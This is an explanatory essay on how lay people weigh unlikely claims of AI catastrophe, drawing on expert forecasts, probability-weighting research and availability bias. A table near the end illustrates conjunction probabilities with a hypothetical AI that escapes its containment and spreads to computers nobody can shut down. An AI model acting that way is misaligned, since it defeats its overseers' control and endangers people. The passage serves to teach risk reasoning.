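# How lay people judge vivid but improbable claims of AI catastrophe

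## What would it mean to misjudge a claim of AI catastrophe?

Some AI researchers and company heads warn that artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, which may mean mass death, a permanent loss of human control over AI, or human extinction. Other researchers think these warnings are far-fetched. Voters, jurors and most judges are lay decision-makers, meaning that they must judge the risk without expertise in AI. They can misjudge a claim by overreacting because it frightens them, or by dismissing it because it sounds unlikely or like science fiction.

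Whether someone has misjudged a claim of AI catastrophe depends on how likely the event is, how bad it would be, and whether their response fits the two taken together. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Coxon's post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, backed him and put the odds of human extinction within the next decade above 10%. Suppose one reader of this warning stops sleeping and wants every AI laboratory shut within days, while another dismisses it as a film plot and goes back to work. We can't tell from their feelings alone whether either has made a mistake.

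The probability of a harm and its size are usually multiplied to give the expected loss. Suppose 10,000 people live below a dam, engineers put the chance of a collapse next year at 1 in 1,000, and a collapse would kill everyone. The expected loss is 10,000 × 1/1,000, or 10 lives. A bad road junction in the same town kills four people in a typical year. If the two repairs cost the same and the town can afford only one, expected loss favors repairing the dam, even though it will almost certainly stand all year without the repair.

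A resident overreacts if she acts as though 10,000 deaths were certain and demands that everyone abandon the town. A resident dismisses the risk if he treats a 1 in 1,000 chance as zero and fixes the junction instead. Someone who would pay extra to avoid losing the whole town at once makes neither error. She has a view about what matters, and she may have reasons not to judge the risks by expected loss alone.

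### How an error can show itself

The dam example works because it takes the engineers' figure as given. Similar figures exist for most familiar hazards. If a driver thinks he has an even chance of crashing this year, an insurer can use the records of similar drivers to show that he is wrong. AI has never caused human extinction, so no such record exists for the claim that Coxon's readers were judging.

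Estimates can still be tested for coherence. A person who thinks extinction by 2050 is more likely than extinction by 2100 has made a mistake whatever the true figures are, because the period up to 2100 includes the period up to 2050. A person whose estimate changes when only the wording of the question changes has also made a mistake. In one survey of the public, college graduates' estimates of AI risk differed by a factor of nearly a million between two ways of asking.

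Experts' estimates can be inconsistent too. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. One random group estimated the probability that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another estimated the probability that human inability to control AI would cause the same outcome. Losing control is one way AI could cause that outcome, so the second probability can't be higher than the first. Yet the median answer was 5% in the first group and 10% in the second, and those can't both be right. The groups' answers differed only slightly, with 47% of the first group and 51% of the second giving at least 10%. Different people answered each question, so no individual contradicted themselves.

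Checking whether a person's answers are coherent is a weaker test than comparing them with a known frequency. Incoherence shows that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one, or whether the person is too frightened or too relaxed.

### What informed people estimate

Expert numbers are confusing partly because they refer to different events. *Extinction of the human species* (2025) notes that one definition of a global catastrophe starts at 10 million deaths and another at 10% of the world's population, about 800 million people. Extinction is more severe still, and "disempowerment" need not involve any deaths.

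Most of the usable figures come from four groups. The first is the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's ninth wave, which ran in May and June 2026. The second group is the specialists and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts) who took part in the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. The third is the AI researchers who answered the 2023 survey. The fourth is 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and related fields who answered a questionnaire in February 2026.

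| Who answered | Outcome they judged | Median estimate, by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | The same | 12% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | The same | 2.13% |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 3% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | The same | 0.38% |
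| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | 5% (within 100 years) |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, cause not stated | 25% |

The LEAP figures depend on how fast AI is assumed to progress. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work. An expert who says 2% and one who says 10% may therefore agree about how dangerous a given AI system would be and disagree only about whether anyone will build it soon.

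The 25% comes from people who mostly chose their work because they already thought the danger was grave, so it is a poor guide to expert opinion in general. Critics suspect the 2023 survey has a milder version of this problem. An article in Scientific American, *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, objected to asking researchers about "extinction" at all. Katja Grace, who led the survey, answers in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) that respondents who had given the subject little or no thought also had a median of 5%, which makes it hard to attribute the result to people who were already worried. She concedes that the question combines extinction with disempowerment, so nobody knows how much of the 5% reflects extinction alone, and she sees some evidence that the share is low.

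Individual experts' estimates vary far more than these medians. Axios, in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), lists the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy's estimate as 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic, thinks AI doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose own estimate is 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone who offers such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

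Experts and superforecasters agree much more closely about smaller disasters. The LEAP survey also covered an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance and the median superforecaster 70%. The public's figure was 35%, which does not fit well with the idea that lay people are simply more alarmed than experts.

### Four months of argument

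If the experts and the superforecasters disagreed only because each side lacked the other's information, discussion should have brought their estimates together. The 2022 tournament tested this. From June to October, 169 forecasters made individual estimates, joined teams, wrote out their reasons and revised their estimates. Nobody can reward a forecaster in 2100 for being right about extinction, so the organisers instead paid for persuasive written arguments and accurate predictions of what the other participants would forecast.

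Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that doubters on the teams pointed to the logistics of killing everyone. They argued that millions of people live in very remote places, that an AI would have little reason to devote resources to hunting them down, and that humans would fight back. More worried team members replied that there are many ways to do it, including engineered pathogens, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains, and that an AI might need to succeed only once.

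Different expectations about when advanced AI will arrive explain some of the gap between superforecasters and AI experts, but not most of it. In a follow-up questionnaire, superforecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%, and the AI experts who replied put it at 2%. On the assumption that AI able to substitute fully for human labour arrives by 2070, the estimates rose to 1% and 6%, so the experts' estimate was still six times as high.

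The famous medians are also less certain than they look. Only about 30 AI experts answered the extinction question, and Grace and colleagues cite a 95% confidence interval of 0.49% to 10% for the experts' median. The superforecasters' interval is 0.10% to 0.75%, so the two overlap slightly. Recruitment also matters. About 42% of the tournament's experts across all fields had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that ranks AI among the gravest threats to humanity, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A reader quotes those shares from the full report in the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023).

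Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side of the debate materially changed the other's views. They think this would be puzzling if the participants had weighed the evidence impartially, but less so if people look for confirmation of what they already believe, especially when they won't live to see their forecasts proved wrong. In support, they point out that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the far future but not about the near future, and overestimated how worried other people were. In the discussion of the results, some participants offered more ordinary explanations, such as slow comment threads, hastily written notes, team loyalty and fatigue, which would explain the failure to persuade without anyone reasoning badly.

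A smaller study then brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptical group at 0.12%, the Forecasting Research Institute reports. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), Molly Hickman, who used to work at the institute, attributes much of that gap to differences in worldview. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found something similar among 111 AI experts. Their beliefs fell into two clusters, one that treats AI as a controllable tool and one that treats it as an uncontrollable agent. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with the concepts of AI safety research. Unfamiliarity may make people less concerned, or people who find the subject silly may not read about it.

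Perhaps track records could settle whom to believe. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute compared the groups in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate on short-range questions. Both groups underestimated AI, superforecasters more so. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. Across four such measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave 24.6%.

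A forecaster can misjudge how fast AI improves and still be right that it won't kill everyone, so the superforecasters' errors about AI progress don't necessarily mean that their 0.38% is too low. Across all participants, short-range accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about extinction. The superforecasters did raise their estimates when they assumed that powerful AI would arrive, which gives some support for a figure above 0.38%.

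### Do such probabilities mean anything?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that estimates of the probability of extinction by AI mislead governments. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. She can count similar past events, as insurers do, but nothing in the past resembles extinction by AI. She can derive the figure from a trusted theory. That works well enough for asteroids, where physics and thousands of observed small impacts allow an estimate for large ones, but no comparable theory covers technology and politics. Or she can offer her own judgment and ask people to trust her record.

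The essay's case against the third route rests on a calculation about two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, so she overstates a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of ten thousand. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their forecasts differ on only one event in a hundred, and even there their scores barely differ. For a floor of ε, the number of forecasts needed to expose her grows as 1/ε⁴ under the logarithmic score, which penalises a forecaster according to the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. Under the Brier score, which uses squared error, it grows as 1/ε⁶. With ε at 0.01, that means roughly a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score and a trillion under the Brier score. No one has a track record that long, so gross exaggeration of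 rare dangers can go undetected.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates tend to be too high, because AI research attracts people who believe AI will transform the world. They set aside the reasons why forecasts might be too low, because they think the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict AI development. That may be a good principle about liberty and government, but it isn't evidence that the risk is small.

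Hickman replies that nobody can avoid estimating, since calling a risk "negligible" is also a forecast, only a vaguer one. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves predict that restricting AI development would probably increase the danger, and she asks by how much. Grace similarly argues that governments rely on a guess about the future whether they rush a technology or regulate it.

The reply seems right that officials need some estimate, since an official who does nothing has acted as though the risk were low enough to allow it. But that need does not make any particular estimate good. Ezra Karger, the tournament study's lead author, concedes in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that researchers do not know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, so the published numbers might be too high or too low. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend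 policies that help across a range of possible risks, which would depend less on these estimates, though someone would still have to decide where the range ends.

People also disagree about what counts as a low number. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, gave a 15% chance of doom and described herself as an optimist. Narayanan and Kapoor would have used that word only for a figure about a thousand times smaller. Axios observes that 10% can be shorthand for deep uncertainty inside an AI lab, but almost nobody would board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing.

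"Improbable" is therefore a contested description of AI catastrophe, and it has two meanings. It can mean less likely than not. Every group median in the table is below 50%, so most informed people consider the catastrophe improbable in that sense. It can also mean unlikely enough to ignore, and informed people disagree about whether AI catastrophe is improbable in that sense. With about eight billion people alive, the superforecasters' 0.38% comes to an expected loss of about 30 million lives, and the AI experts' 3% to 240 million. When the tournament's organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among the threats to humanity, both groups gave AI the largest share.

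## Why are small probabilities sometimes ignored and sometimes inflated?

Suppose a voter hears that superforecasters put the chance of extinction by AI at 0.38% and AI experts put it at 3%. If she went by expected loss, she would give the second figure about eight times as much weight as the first. Psychologists have studied how people respond to small stated probabilities for about fifty years, mostly with gambles and insurance, and few people respond in proportion. Some treat a small chance as zero, while others give it several times its numerical weight. Their response depends largely on how strongly they feel about the outcome and how they learned the odds.

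### Seven dollars to avoid a 1% chance

Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, compared an emotional outcome with an unemotional one. They asked some people to imagine an experiment that carried a chance of a "short, painful, but not dangerous electric shock", and others to imagine one that carried a chance of losing $20. Each person said how much they would pay to avoid taking part. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, gives the median answers:

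| Outcome to avoid | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

The amount people pay to avoid losing money follows the odds fairly well, but the amount they pay to avoid a shock hardly changes with the odds. People offered $10 to escape a 99% chance of a shock and $7 to escape a 1% chance. If $10 is the right price for the first, expected loss makes the second worth about 10 cents. Nobody knows what avoiding a shock should be worth, so we can't say whether $7 is too much or $10 too little, but the two prices are inconsistent with expected loss.

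Sunstein calls this pattern probability neglect. People react to how bad an outcome would be and pay little attention to how likely it is. He accepts that large differences in probability often affect what people choose, but much less than they should when emotions are strong.

Emotion may not be the whole explanation. *Valuing Money and Things* proposes that anyone can take 1% of a sum of money because it is already a number, whereas most other outcomes are hard to combine with a probability, whether or not they are frightening. Human extinction is both frightening and hard to quantify, so either explanation predicts that people will be insensitive to its probability. Calmer language should help if the difficulty is fear, while a figure for expected deaths should help if the difficulty is the lack of a number.

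In an experiment, Sunstein asked 83 law students at the University of Chicago for the most they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. The risk was either 1 in 1,000,000 or 1 in 100,000, and half the students read a gruesome description of the cancer.

| Description | Mean payment, 1 in 1,000,000 | Mean payment, 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | $71 | $194 |
| Gruesome | $133 | $241 |

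A tenfold increase in risk raised the mean payment by 173% when the description was plain and by 81% when it was gruesome. Sunstein calls this difference suggestive but acknowledges that it is not statistically significant. It is also large only in percentage terms, since the increases in dollars were similar, at $123 and $108. The experiment better supports the simpler finding that a tenfold increase in risk only about doubled what the students would pay overall.

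People can be insensitive to differences between small probabilities even without strong emotion. Sunstein describes work by Howard Kunreuther and colleagues, who found that people offered to pay about the same premium to insure against risks of 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million. Each person saw only one of the figures, and "1 in a million" means little to most people unless they have something to compare it with.

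The probability of a harm can also affect people's decisions without much affecting their feelings. In a study of risky investments that Sunstein cites, the probability of a loss changed the price people would pay but barely changed how worried they felt. A voter who worries about an AI catastrophe might therefore still consider how likely it is when she votes.

Sunstein's larger concern is how probability neglect affects government. When a frightening outcome holds the public's attention, officials come under pressure to act even if it is very unlikely, and politicians and campaigners can exploit this. He recommends cost-benefit analysis as a check, because an agency can't calculate the benefit of preventing a harm without estimating how likely the harm is. He also argues that American courts were already treating probability neglect as a legal fault, without using the term. In a 1980 case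 about benzene, the Supreme Court ruled that the workplace safety agency couldn't regulate a chemical merely because it could cause cancer, and had to show a "significant" risk. The Court suggested that a one-in-a-billion chance of cancer would not qualify and that a one-in-a-thousand chance might.

### How much a 1% chance counts

Probability neglect describes a tendency but not its size, whereas the related idea of probability weighting has a formula. Probability weighting is part of prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose between risky options. In this theory, people multiply the value of an outcome by a "decision weight", which can be larger or smaller than the outcome's probability. The weight is separate from belief, so someone can know that a chance is 1% and still choose as though it were higher.

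In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) estimated these weights from the choices of 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford. A computer asked each student to choose between a gamble and a series of certain gains or losses, narrowing the range until it found the certain amount that the student considered equal to the gamble. The median student treated a 1% chance of losing $400 as equivalent to losing $14 for certain, although the expected loss is $4. A 99% chance of losing $400 was equivalent to a certain loss of $380, slightly less than the expected loss of $396.

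For losses, the formula that Tversky and Kahneman fitted to such answers is

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{g}}{\left(p^{g} + (1-p)^{g}\right)^{1/g}}, \qquad g = 0.69$$

Here p is the stated probability and w(p) is the weight it receives. If g were 1, the weight would equal the probability. For a 1% chance, 0.01 to the power 0.69 is 0.0417, and 0.99 to the same power is 0.9931. Their sum is 1.0348, which raised to the power 1/0.69 is 1.0508. Dividing 0.0417 by 1.0508 gives 0.0397, so a 1% chance counts as about 4%. For a chance of one in a million, the top of the fraction is 0.0000724 and the bottom is almost exactly 1, so it counts as about 72 in a million.

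| Stated probability | Weight in the choice |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 72 in a million |
| 0.38% | 2.1% |
| 1% | 4.0% |
| 3% | 8.1% |
| 10% | 17% |
| 50% | 45% |
| 99% | 95% |

The formula inflates every small probability but shrinks the ratios between them. The AI experts' 3% is about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%, yet its weight is only about four times as large. A voter who followed this formula would overweight both figures and give too little weight to the disagreement between the two groups.

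The curve fits Rottenstreich and Hsee's money results well. Multiplying $20 by the weights for 1% and 99% gives about 80 cents and $19, close to the $1 and $18 that people offered. For the shock, however, the curve's prediction is far too low. A person who would pay $10 to avoid a 99% chance of a shock should, on this curve, pay about 42 cents to avoid a 1% chance, but the median answer was $7. In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, Rottenstreich and Hsee conclude that no single curve fits all outcomes. They propose that the curve bends more sharply for emotional outcomes, so that the weight jumps higher as soon as the outcome becomes possible and then changes less as the probability rises.

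Overweighting doesn't seem to result from small stakes or careless answers. Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment in Beijing in which students could earn about three times their normal monthly income in one session. Even at the highest stakes, the students valued a 5% chance of winning at about three times its expected value. However, this was a chance of a gain, not a loss.

The formula has less support for the very small probabilities that matter most here. The lowest probability that Tversky and Kahneman tested was 1%, and they describe the fit as reasonably good only between 5% and 95%. The weight for one in a million is therefore extrapolated to a probability ten thousand times smaller than any they tested. They also predicted caution about unlikely losses only "provided the outcomes are not extreme", so that prediction does not cover human extinction.

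In the 1979 paper that introduced prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky had already warned that people find extreme probabilities hard to grasp, and so may either overweight a very unlikely event or ignore it altogether. If so, the smooth curve near zero could be an average of these two responses, and few individuals might behave as it describes.

### Some pay nothing and others pay far too much

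Both responses appear in insurance experiments. McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993), in *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, had people bid real money for insurance against a $4 loss, at probabilities from 1% to 90%. Average bids were close to the expected loss except at 1%, where the bids split into two groups. The expected loss was then 4 cents, but some people bid nothing and others bid much more than 4 cents.

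When the researchers raised the loss to $40 and kept the probability at 1%, the split appeared again and lasted through 50 rounds. Practice may teach people little about a risk like this, since the chance of having no losses in 50 rounds is about 60%. Someone who never insures will usually feel vindicated, and someone who always overpays won't learn how much less she could have paid.

One explanation for bids of zero is that people treat a risk below some threshold as zero. Slovic, Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues proposed this in *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977), after finding that people bought more insurance against likely small losses than against unlikely large ones. In one version, participants faced six imaginary urns, each holding 1,000 balls, and lost points for drawing a blue ball unless they had bought insurance. One urn held a single blue ball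 that carried a loss of 1,000 points, and another held 250 blue balls that each carried a loss of 4 points. For every urn, the expected loss and the price of insurance were both one point.

That preference has not held up well. Theil (2000), in *To Insure or not to Insure?*, points out that Hershey and Schoemaker got the opposite result in 1980 with similar questions. He then put six matching risks to 118 students in Vienna, describing the losses in money and the odds as losses per thousand. About 60% chose to insure against the rarest and largest loss, and only 28% against the most likely and smallest. Theil concludes that the 1977 result was an artefact of the urns and points.

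He may be right, but he reached his explanation by pooling groups from studies that differed in more than their wording. The Vienna result also doesn't rule out a threshold, because about 40% of the students still declined to insure against the largest loss. Declining wasn't necessarily a mistake, because the premium equalled the expected loss, and someone who judged only by expected loss would have had no reason to prefer either choice.

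The split has stronger support than the 1977 preference. *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* (Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger, 2012) used large sums of money and very small probabilities, and again many people would pay nothing while many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. Fewer people paid nothing when they had only ambiguous information about the odds than when they knew the exact odds, and the rest paid more. Raising an ambiguous probability a thousandfold had almost no effect on what people would pay, and their worry mattered much more than how likely they thought the loss was. The ambiguous odds make this study closer than most insurance experiments to the position of someone judging AI catastrophe, for which no exact odds exist.

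People sometimes handle such problems well. In *Insurance Decision-Making For Rare Events*, Kunreuther and Mark Pauly told participants the probability and cost of a hurricane and let them decide whether to buy insurance over many periods. Of the participants, 63% behaved consistently with expected utility theory, the standard model of rational choice under risk, although the study couldn't rule out that they were following some other rule.

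People may also be unusually cautious about insurance. *Exaggerated Risk* cites several experiments in which people took fewer risks when a choice was presented as insurance than when the same choice was presented as a gamble. More people might therefore ignore a small risk outside insurance experiments than in them.

### Learning the odds from experience

In all these experiments, someone described the risk before people chose. Most people learn about everyday risks by living with them. In 2004 Ralph Hertwig and colleagues compared the two ways of learning. Some participants read the odds of each gamble. Others pressed two unlabelled buttons on a screen as often as they liked, seeing one possible outcome each time, before making a choice that counted.

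In one problem, people chose between a small certain loss and a 10% chance of a loss about ten times as large. Roughly two in three of those who read the odds took the certain loss, compared with fewer than one in three of those who had instead drawn sample outcomes themselves. People who read about a rare event tended to give it too much weight, as prospect theory predicts, while people who learned from experience acted as though it were less likely than it was.

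Small samples explain much of this. A typical participant pressed the buttons only about 15 times in total, or seven or eight times each. An outcome with a 10% chance fails to appear in seven draws almost half the time, and someone who has never seen it can easily conclude that it doesn't happen. Dirk Wulff and colleagues later pooled more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people and confirmed the gap between description and experience, which they traced mainly to people sampling too little. Some of the gap remained when sampling error was practically eliminated, so people may also weigh experienced odds differently.

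Homeowners on a flood plain are in a similar position. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1985), in *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior*, calculate that a flood with a 1% chance each year has a 22% chance of striking at least once in 25 years. A family therefore has a 78% chance of seeing no flood in that time, and it couldn't tell from that experience whether its house was safe or risky.

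People have no past cases to draw on when they judge a harm that has never happened. If a disaster had a constant 7% chance of happening each year, ten years would still pass without one nearly half the time. AI systems are also changing quickly, so the record of earlier systems may be a poor guide to later ones. For human extinction, the record would contain no cases whether the risk had been large or small, because only survivors could consult it.

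The experiments therefore predict opposite errors about AI catastrophe, depending on where people get their information. Someone who has used a chatbot for several years without incident, and judges AI by that experience, is likely to underweight the danger. Someone who reads that an expert puts the chance at 3% may overweight it or ignore it entirely. Many people have both kinds of information, and Hertwig's experiment can't show which has more influence, because none of his participants had both. The prediction about chatbot users is also an extrapolation, because the participants who pressed buttons were sampling the same gamble they would later face, while everyday chatbot use doesn't sample the risk that worries experts.

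### When it makes sense to ignore a small chance

Ignoring a small probability can also be sensible. Slovic and colleagues argued in 1985 that people have "a finite reservoir of concern". Anyone who tried to attend to every remote threat would have no time for anything else. Kunreuther and Pauly (2004) reach a similar conclusion from economics in *Neglecting Disaster*. Finding out the true probability of a rare event takes time and effort, and a rational person may not look if these outweigh the likely benefit of knowing. A voter with a job and children has this excuse for not studying AI risk, but a juror has less of one because the parties bring the evidence to her.

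Some philosophers defend ignoring tiny probabilities for a different reason. Imagine that a stranger demands $10 and threatens to kill a trillion people by magic if you refuse. If you think there is a one-in-a-billion chance that he is telling the truth, the expected loss from refusing is 1,000 lives. If you become more sceptical, he can name a larger number. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging. Most people think it is obviously right to keep the $10, so multiplying probabilities by stakes can't always be the right way to decide.

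A fixed cut-off is also unreliable, because the size of a probability depends on how we divide up the risk. Sunstein cites a study in which 90% of people said they would not wear a seat belt after learning that the chance of dying on a single car trip was about 1 in 4 million. Slovic and colleagues use a similar figure, 1 in 3.5 million, and estimate that over 50 years of driving, or about 40,000 trips, the chance of being killed is 1% and the chance of at least one disabling injury is 33%. A driver who ignored every risk below one in a million would never wear a seat belt, and would accept a lifetime risk that she would probably reject if she considered all her trips together.

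The same arithmetic applies to AI. The superforecasters' 0.38% comes to about 1 in 20,000 a year if spread evenly from 2022 to 2100, which sounds much easier to dismiss. The number of people at risk also matters. Sunstein thinks one person can reasonably ignore a risk of 1 in 500,000, but a government should expect 400 deaths if all 200 million of its people face that risk.

On the median estimates of either group, AI catastrophe is far too probable for warnings about it to be a case of Pascal's mugging. Even 0.38% is nearly four times the one-in-a-thousand risk that the Supreme Court thought might be significant, though the Court was discussing cancer, not extinction. Someone could still make the comparison if they believe the true figure is one in a billion, or if they think, like Narayanan and Kapoor, that the published estimates are too weakly supported to guide policy. The dispute is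 then about the evidence for the estimates, and the stranger in Pascal's mugging offers no evidence of his magic powers.

However, poor evidence for a probability doesn't make the probability small. Sunstein makes an exception for cases where nobody can assign a probability. He says people might then do well to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule known as maximin. A person who distrusts every published estimate could therefore be more cautious about AI than someone who accepts the superforecasters' figure. But maximin helps only if one of the options is free of catastrophe, and Narayanan and Kapoor think restricting AI development would probably increase the danger.

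## Does a vivid story make a catastrophe seem more likely?

In the experiments on gambles and insurance, researchers mostly gave people a probability and recorded what they did with it. A voter often hears a story about AI catastrophe without being told how likely it is, so she has to estimate that herself, and she may judge by how easily she can think of examples.

Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, named this shortcut the availability heuristic. It usually works because common events tend to be easier to recall than rare ones. It goes wrong when something other than frequency makes examples easy to recall. In one study, 152 people judged whether each of five consonants, including K and R, appears more often as the first or third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of the letters. People can easily think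 of words that start with K, but hardly anyone can search their memory by third letter. In another version of the study, paying people for accuracy made no difference.

Fame has a similar effect. Tversky and Kahneman played people a list of 39 names, 19 of famous people of one sex and 20 of less famous people of the other. Of the 99 people asked whether the list had more men or women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

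### Tornadoes and lightning

In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues looked for the same error in judgments about danger. They told 40 people that road accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year and asked them to estimate the deaths from 40 other causes. They also counted how often each cause appeared in a local newspaper.

| Cause | Actual deaths a year | Average estimate | Newspaper appearances |
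|---|---|---|---|
| Lightning | 107 | 128 | 1 |
| Tornadoes | 90 | 688 | 36 |
| Drowning | 7,380 | 1,989 | 47 |
| Fire | 7,380 | 3,814 | 94 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 0 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 278 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 12 |

People overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones, so the tornado figure alone is weak evidence that vividness raises estimates. Comparing causes that kill similar numbers of people is more informative. Lightning killed slightly more people than tornadoes, but participants' estimate for tornadoes was about five times higher. Fire and drowning killed the same number, but the estimate for fire was almost twice as high.

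In each of these pairs, the cause with more newspaper coverage got the higher estimate. That doesn't prove that newspapers caused the errors, because editors may choose to cover deaths that readers already find gripping. People couldn't avoid the biases even after Lichtenstein and colleagues described them and asked people to try.

People had died in all of these ways many times. Tversky and Kahneman suggested in 1973 that when an event seems unique, people judge its likelihood by trying to construct a story that leads to it from the present. If they can't think of a plausible story, they treat the event as impossible or very unlikely, and if one story is especially compelling, they treat the event as probable. Tversky and Kahneman were speculating, but later experiments tested parts of the idea.

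### Why each added step lowers the probability

In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students before the 1976 US presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory gave him a better chance of winning than those who imagined a Ford victory did. In a second experiment, students who imagined a good season for a college football team were more likely to predict that it would reach a major bowl game, but their predictions of its season record didn't change. Asking students to explain the outcome as well as imagine it had no further effect in either experiment.

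A story can also make an outcome seem more likely by supplying a cause. In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of students in Canada to estimate the probability that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people in the following year. Their average estimate was 2.2%. Another group estimated the probability that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood, and their average was 3.1%. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely.

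Professional forecasters made the same kind of error. At a conference in Istanbul, one group put the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983 at 0.14%. Another group put the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations at 0.47%.

Different people answered the two questions, and the mention of Poland may have reminded forecasters of a real danger that the first group had overlooked. If so, the first group's 0.14% was too low, and the story partly corrected the oversight. But that explanation doesn't apply to another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, in which the same people saw both options. They asked 115 students whether a man chosen at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. Of these students, 58% wrongly chose the second. When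 the question combined one man's heart attack with an unrelated man's age, the error rate fell to 29%, which suggests that the link between age and heart attacks had made the longer description convincing.

The probability that two steps both happen is

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A) \times P(B \text{ given } A)$$

The last term can't be more than 1, so adding a step can never raise the total. It lowers the total unless the new step is certain to follow. Consider an invented story about AI in which each step has an invented probability:

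| Step | Chance, if the earlier steps happen | Chance of the story so far |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system escapes the environment meant to contain it | 30% | 30% |
| It spreads to computers that nobody can shut down | 50% | 15% |
| It causes mass death | 10% | 1.5% |

A story made up of likely steps can still be unlikely as a whole. If a story has ten steps, each 90% likely once the earlier ones have happened, it has only a 35% chance of coming true. Yet each added step may make the story more coherent, and so easier to believe. Tversky and Kahneman note that a lawyer can strengthen a case by guessing at a motive, although the guess can only make the account less probable.

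A catastrophe can be much more likely than any one story of how it happens. If a disaster could happen in 20 mutually exclusive ways, each with a 0.5% chance, its total probability would be 10%. Showing that one of them was impossible would lower the total only to 9.5%. Tversky and Kahneman warn that people who judge by scenarios tend to rate an outcome that needs a series of likely steps above an equally probable one that could happen in many unlikely ways. Someone who hears one detailed account of an AI catastrophe might therefore overestimate the chance of that account and underestimate the chance of catastrophe overall. Scenarios can show that an outcome is feasible, but they are a poor way to measure how likely it is.

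### Vivid messages persuade less than people expect

Campaigners may not make a danger seem likely just by describing it vividly. Pictures, concrete words or a personal story can make a message vivid, but availability depends on what the listener can later bring to mind. She might not remember a vivid message, and even if she does, it might not change her judgment.

Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the laboratory evidence in 1982 and concluded that the vividness effect was "weak if existent at all" (quoted in Blondé and Girandola, 2016). In *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness*, Blondé and Girandola combined 43 experiments with 7,575 participants in total and found that vivid messages shifted attitudes by 0.31 standard deviations on average. With an effect of that size, a typical person who received the vivid message would be more persuaded than about 62% of those who received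 the plain one, where 50% would mean no effect. Without the most extreme results, the average fell to 0.17, or about 57%.

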